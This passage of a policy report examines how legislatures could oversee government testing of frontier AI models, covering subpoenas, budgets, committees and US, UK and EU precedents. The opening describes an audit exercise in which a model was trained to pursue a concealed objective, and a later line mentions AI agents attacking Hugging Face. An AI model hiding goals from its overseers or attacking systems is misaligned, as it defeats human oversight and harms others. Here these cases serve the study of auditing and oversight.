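An AI auditor could do something similar by asking a developer to plant a hidden flaw in a model and submit it to the government's testers along with ordinary models. In a comparable exercise in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could use the model only as a customer would, without access to its weights or training data. If government testers missed a planted flaw for the same reason, the auditor should recommend giving them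 more access to models.

An inspector general would need outside specialists to design such a test and would have to keep it secret from the testers. One drawback is that the developer would know about the test, and its staff work with the testers. A university or public laboratory could instead prepare a model with openly available weights, but the testers might then realize that it wasn't a normal submission.

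## Giving the legislature the means to oversee

An auditor who finds that officials ignored a dangerous test result can report it but can't make anyone act. Legislators can question the officials in public, put conditions on their budget and rewrite the law they work under. But most legislators have little time for AI and few technical staff, so the quality of their oversight depends heavily on which committee does the work and who advises it.

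### What each tool can do

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming officials | A nominee's views and investments | Who runs the body | Misses acting heads and officials whom a secretary appoints |
| Budgets | What the body spends and on what | Its size and tasks | Cuts hurt the work as well as the people responsible |
| Hearings | Officials' explanations, on the record | Little directly | Witnesses can give vague answers |
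| Subpoenas | Documents and unwilling witnesses' testimony | Nothing directly | Hard to enforce against the executive branch |
| Required reports | Comparable facts every year | Nothing directly | Members may not read them |
| Expiry dates | Evidence that supporters need to win renewal | Whether powers continue | Powers can lapse by accident |

Senators have the most influence over a nominee before the vote, when they can ask for a promise to publish test results. They can't enforce the promise in court, but they can delay the department's next nominee if the official breaks it. But CAISI's director doesn't need Senate confirmation, and neither would the under secretary in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

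Congress can withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency does something. For example, it could give CAISI $10 million but release the last $2 million only after the centre publishes its overdue assessments. This would put pressure on the Commerce Secretary, but much less on a White House official who had ordered the delay.

Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone. In the Senate, the chairs of the Commerce, Judiciary and Banking committees generally need a committee vote or the agreement of their committee's most senior minority member, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee only has to notify its most senior minority member. Committees can change these rules when the new Congress begins.

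If a company defies a Senate subpoena, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it. The 1978 law that allows this doesn't cover executive officials acting in their official capacity, and the Justice Department can decline to prosecute them for contempt. So a committee that wants the government's messages to OpenAI about a release may get them faster from OpenAI.

Congress can't let a committee cancel a regulator's decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to cancel such a decision, and the president can veto that law.

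### Inspections and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of overseeing an agency. In a "police patrol" system, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, legislators give citizens and interest groups ways to learn what the agency is doing, and legislators step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because legislators on patrol spend time on decisions that bother nobody, while a legislator who acts on a complaint helps a voter and gets the credit.

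Fire alarms work less well for AI testing because companies are better informed than the people their models put at risk. A company notices at once when officials delay its model for two months, and it has lobbyists in Washington. If officials approve a dangerous model after a careless test, the people at risk may not find out until the model harms them. If Congress waits for complaints, it will therefore hear mostly that the regulator is too strict. Government testers and company researchers could report that the regulator is too lenient, but they may lose their jobs for doing so.

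A 1912 law protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress, though employees with classified information have to use special channels. Company researchers have weaker protection. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, but the July FRONTIER text has no whistleblower section. Even with better protection, Congress would need to do some checks of its own without waiting for someone to report a problem. Committee staff could choose five releases a year without warning and read the complete government file on each.

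### The dispute over a new committee

After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to create a select committee on AI in January. The committee would have subpoena power, recommend laws, and have bipartisan membership and leadership, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Senator Ben Ray Luján also wants one, as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed the idea in a letter to the two Democrats competing to become majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

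One of the two, Chris Van Hollen, replied by proposing a joint committee of both houses. He argued that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator Slotkin, who supported him for leader, wants a joint committee modelled on the one for atomic energy. She told TIME that the country has put limits on a dangerous new technology before (Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The Senate can create a select committee by itself. A joint committee also needs the House's agreement, but it could save officials from testifying twice.

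The other candidate, Chuck Schumer, won on December 1, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). His spokesperson had told Newsweek that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs. Senators had many reasons for their votes, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the joint committee. Schumer has so far worked through the existing committees.

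Committee chairs rarely campaign in public against a new committee, but the chairs of four Senate committees have the most to lose. Commerce oversees NIST and therefore CAISI, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs oversees the federal cybersecurity agency, and Armed Services and Intelligence oversee the National Security Agency. Senators become chairs largely through seniority, so some have waited decades for the post and won't want to give up its most important subject. They can also reasonably argue that they already know these agencies and write the laws that govern them. Hickenlooper seems to have expected this resistance, since he wrote that a select committee "could complement" the existing ones.

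Bipartisan leadership can also cause deadlock. If every subpoena needed support from both parties, either party could block an inquiry into its own president. Requiring the chair to consult the other party, without giving it a veto, would keep some of the cooperation and avoid the deadlock.

### Lessons from atomic energy and homeland security

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had more power than any AI committee is likely to get. It had nine members from each house and could send bills to both. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Many members served for years and learned enough to argue with the commission's experts. In 1957 the committee's long public hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests gave the public far more information than it had before. *Government of the Atom* (Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal,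 1963) calls it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

The committee used much of this power to promote nuclear energy. Its members pressed the commission to develop reactors faster. Two of them, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, gave their names to the 1957 law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. By the 1970s critics accused the committee of protecting the industry, and few other committees had the authority or knowledge to hold their own inquiry. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

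When Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, the government owned nearly all American nuclear technology. The committee therefore mainly oversaw a government programme, and it came to share that programme's goals. An AI committee would face at least as great a risk of capture, because the private companies that build frontier models would lobby it and could fund its members' campaigns.

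Too many congressional committees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and recommended one main committee in each house. Both houses gave a committee the main role, but others kept much of the work. In the Senate, Commerce kept airport security and the Coast Guard, while Judiciary kept most of immigration. By 2013 more than 100 committees and subcommittees were involved. Officials spent a lot of time repeating themselves, and could cite one committee's instructions to resist another's.

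A select committee that took no jurisdiction from existing committees could easily become one more place for officials to testify. Giving it sole jurisdiction would risk repeating the history of the atomic energy committee. The Senate reduced this risk when it created its intelligence committee in 1976 by reserving seats for members of four related committees. It could reserve seats on an AI committee for members of Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The new committee could run the investigations and hire the technical staff, while the older ones could keep writing the bills and hold their own inquiries when they thought it had become too lenient.

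### Technical advice for legislators

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 studies. In its last years the office had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, close to $50 million in today's money. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The OTA usually set out the options and their consequences without recommending one, which helped members of both parties use its work.

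Its studies sometimes annoyed powerful people. In the 1980s the office doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence could protect the whole population, and the plan's supporters attacked the work. But the office closed mainly because the Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress. Critics also said that other offices could do the job, and that big studies, which often took well over a year, came too late to inform the relevant votes.

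GAO took over some of this work. It began with a trial in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The team writes technology assessments and two-page explanations for members. Also in 2019, a National Academy of Public Administration study for Congress recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving the OTA.

Van Hollen wants to bring back the OTA as an office independent of the executive branch. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. A second source of advice would be especially useful if GAO's next head turned out to be partisan. But a revived office would have to work much faster than the old one. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is known for four-page briefings, which would suit most AI questions better than the old OTA's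 reports. A team of 30 specialists would cost $12 million a year, using the earlier figure of $400,000 each.

### Britain and the European Union

British select committees have weaker powers than American ones but a more established procedure for getting answers. MPs elect most of the chairs by secret ballot, so party leaders can't simply install an ally. The science and technology committee can question ministers and UK AISI's leaders, and the government normally replies to its reports in writing within two months. The committee can't block an appointment or cut the institute's budget, and in practice it can't punish a witness who refuses to appear.

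Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London studied seven of these committees in *Selective Influence* (2011) and estimated that governments carried out about 40% of their recommendations. Many of those recommendations asked for small changes, but the figure is respectable for bodies that can only persuade. The planned move of UK AISI to the prime minister's office could weaken scrutiny for a while, because select committees are mostly organised by department. MPs should decide which committee will question the institute before it moves.

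Members of the European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees formed a joint group to monitor how the Commission carries out the AI Act. They can question the AI Office's staff, but Parliament can't dismiss the office's head. Parliament can only force out the whole Commission, by a two-thirds majority of votes cast, which is far too drastic a response to a problem such as a late evaluation.

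Parliament has more precise control over the 10^25 threshold for models that pose systemic risk. If the Commission wants to change it, Parliament has three months to object, and the change fails if a majority of all its members object. American legislators would have no such veto under the FRONTIER Act. The AI Act also requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, but the Commission may be too lenient in reviewing its own office.

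### Overseeing secret tests

The National Security Agency's tests are classified, and developers' files contain trade secrets. In September 2026, Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). A briefing is useful, but officials choose what to present, so somebody working for Congress has to read the test records to check their account.

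The intelligence committees are the main precedent. Congress created them in 1976 and 1977, after investigations showed that American agencies had illegally spied on citizens. Members get access to secrets because of their office, while their staff need security clearances. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", the same words Congress had used for the atomic energy committee.

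The Senate committee's five-year investigation of the CIA's interrogation of prisoners showed how much this access can achieve. Its staff went through more than six million pages, and in 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House. During the investigation, CIA employees improperly searched computers the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised.

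Access without staff is worth much less. In 2003 officials told Senator Jay Rockefeller about a secret surveillance programme but did not let him consult his staff or outside experts. He wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate what he had heard. A senator who was told a model's cyberattack scores without expert help would not know whether the test was any good.

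An AI oversight committee therefore needs a legal right to see complete test files and a few engineers with security clearances. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, since a company can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because the documents are commercially valuable. Committees usually agree to protect such material, and members who see it should not own shares in the developers. The committee could still publish how many models the government tested, how many caused serious concern and how often officials overruled the testers, because those numbers would not help an attacker.

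### Expiry dates

Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI's new legal authority would have expired after three years. An expiry date forces a busy legislature to look at the agency again. It also gives members who want changes some bargaining power, because the agency's supporters need their votes to renew it. For example, the debate before Congress renewed a foreign surveillance law in 2024 drew attention to FBI agents' improper searches for information about Americans, and Congress tightened the rules.

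But powers can expire even when nearly everyone wants to keep them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed, so federal inspectors could no longer enforce security rules at about 3,200 plants.

CAISI might survive if the law lapsed, since Congress already funds it without an authorisation, but it would lose the powers the law gave it, such as licensing auditors. The approaching expiry date could also make experts hesitate to join, and companies that disliked a new rule could delay complying in the hope that it would disappear.

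Supporters of the draft could answer that its override of state laws would end after three years too. Companies that valued the override would have a reason to help renew the whole law, including CAISI's powers. But those companies could also demand a weaker CAISI in return for their help.

Three years is probably too short for a fair review. If officials took a year to write the rules and companies took another to comply, Congress would have only a few months of results when it began to debate renewal. Congress would do better to give CAISI permanent authority and put an expiry date on the override of state laws. GAO could evaluate CAISI in the third year, and the law could guarantee a vote in both houses on GAO's findings.

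### The new caucus and the Congress of January 2027

On November 19, 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, two Democrats and a Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It has 26 members, including seven Republicans, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). The caucus plans to work on bills together and to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members soon after a serious incident. Whitesides hopes to help bills reach the House floor, and says most other groups in the House focus on educating members or on legislation within one party.

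The caucus is a voluntary group, so it can't issue subpoenas or approve bills, and its 26 members are only 6% of the House. But it could bring together the companies involved in an incident and outside experts within days, while a committee prepared a proper inquiry. Members had no regular group of their own to do this when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Democrats will control both houses, and their committees' subpoenas, from January 3, 2027. Members' announced plans cover more than safety testing. The late November entries in Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned inquiries, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), mostly concern Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Members want to know whether the company obeyed export controls and what part officials played in the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Some Republicans have asked similar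 questions.

The Nvidia inquiry could also help AI safety oversight, because the Commerce Department runs both export controls and CAISI. Committee staff who obtain the department's records for the inquiry could learn how it makes decisions about CAISI. But a scandal about a famous executive could take up most of the attention and staff time that Congress has for AI. Committees could avoid this by assigning a few people to follow CAISI and the classified tests all year.

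### Signs that oversight is working

In 2023 Schumer organised nine private "AI Insight Forums", at which senators met technology executives and others. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run a group that campaigns on AI policy, object that the Senate never released a full public record of them. Their article *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) argues that this secrecy is partly why several bipartisan bills failed, because the press and public could not follow the proposals or see why they mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. It is hard to know how much open hearings would have changed, since bills on popular subjects often fail anyway. But a public record would at least have let outsiders check what the executives told senators.

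The report that followed had little force as oversight. In it, the Senate AI Working Group encouraged the executive branch to share updates and study results with Congress "in a timely fashion", which an administration could ignore without breaking any law. A statute that set a deadline, listed what to report and named the official responsible would have been much harder to ignore.

Hearings can improve how agencies behave. Brian Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), compared similar agency failures and found that the ones committees had examined in hearings were less likely to happen again. Committees may pick problems that are easier to fix, which would exaggerate the effect, but the result is still a reason to take hearings seriously.

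The pause in CAISI's public reports, which members of both parties have already criticised, would be a good test for the new Congress. A serious committee would get the written order before the hearing, to learn who gave it and the reason they gave. It would then ask the Commerce Secretary for a publication date, and withhold money or delay a nominee if the reports had not appeared by that date. At a weak hearing, members would accept the Secretary's assurance that publication will resume in due course and move on to the next question. By the end of 2027, anyone could judge the result by counting CAISI's reports on American models.
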